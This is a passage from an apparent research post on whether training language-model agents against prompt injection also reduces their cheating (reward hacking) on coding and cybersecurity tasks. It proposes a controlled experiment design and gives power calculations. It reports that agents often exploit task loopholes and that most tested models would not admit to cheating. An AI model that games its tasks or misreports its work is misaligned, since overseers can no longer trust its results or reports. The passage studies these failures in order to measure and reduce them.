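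More capable models did not cheat less either. Across the 22 models, how often a model tried to cheat with no instruction had a rank correlation of about 0.23 with how many exercises it solved honestly under the detailed ban. That is too close to zero to mean much with so few models, and the positive sign would mean that stronger models cheated slightly more. Capability may therefore be a less important common cause here than in Ren and colleagues' data.

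The results also suggest a more precise version of the carry-over hypothesis. Training a model to follow the instruction hierarchy might make it obey a developer's explicit rule against cheating more reliably, but the training has no rule to reinforce if nobody mentions cheating.

### How to test for carry-over directly

A controlled test would begin with several copies of one model and give them different further training.

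| Copy | Further training |
|---|---|
| Hardened | Ordinary tasks containing injections from an attacker that keeps learning |
| Control | The same tasks and the same amount of training, without injections |
| Trained against cheating | The same tasks, with a penalty for cheating |

The main comparison is between the hardened copy and the control. Both start from the same weights and practise the same tasks, so differences in developer or original capability can't explain a gap between their cheating rates. The copy trained against cheating shows whether the test can detect an improvement. If its cheating rate doesn't fall either, a null result for the hardened copy is only weak evidence that hardening doesn't reduce cheating. The extra training for all three copies needs graders that are hard to fool, or it may itself teach cheating.

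The researchers would first attack every copy with an adaptive attacker not used in training, to confirm that the hardened copy was more robust. They would then measure cheating on tasks with no hostile text. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) provides a suitable set of coding and command-line tasks with detectable loopholes built in, so a program can identify cheating without a judge model. Asking the agents whether they had cheated would not be a good substitute. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it.

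Each task should run under several conditions. One would not mention cheating and another would forbid it, to test whether hardening helps only when there is a rule to obey. Efroni's study varies how much the prompt reveals about the loophole, so it also covers exploits that the prompt's writer didn't foresee. Another condition could show the agent a teammate's cheat, using Vaid's shared record. If the hardened copy cheated less only in that condition, the training would have made it harder to influence without making it more honest.

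The researchers need more than one set of tasks, because cheating rates depend heavily on the task. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in 30% of the Cybench exercises with no instruction. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) reports that the evaluation organisation METR found cheating attempts in about 80% of runs on an early version of a task set called MirrorCode. The researchers should also count honest completions, since an agent that has learned to abandon anything suspicious will cheat less often just by finishing less work.

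The number of runs needed depends on the size of the effect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each copy needs about

n = 7.84 · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

independent runs. A fall from 20% to 10% takes about 200, and a fall from 20% to 15% takes about 900. Repeated runs of one scenario are not independent, so most of these should be different tasks. The training itself also varies by chance, and a single hardened copy might cheat less through luck. Several copies of each kind, trained from different random seeds, would guard against that, and open models of moderate size would keep the computation affordable.
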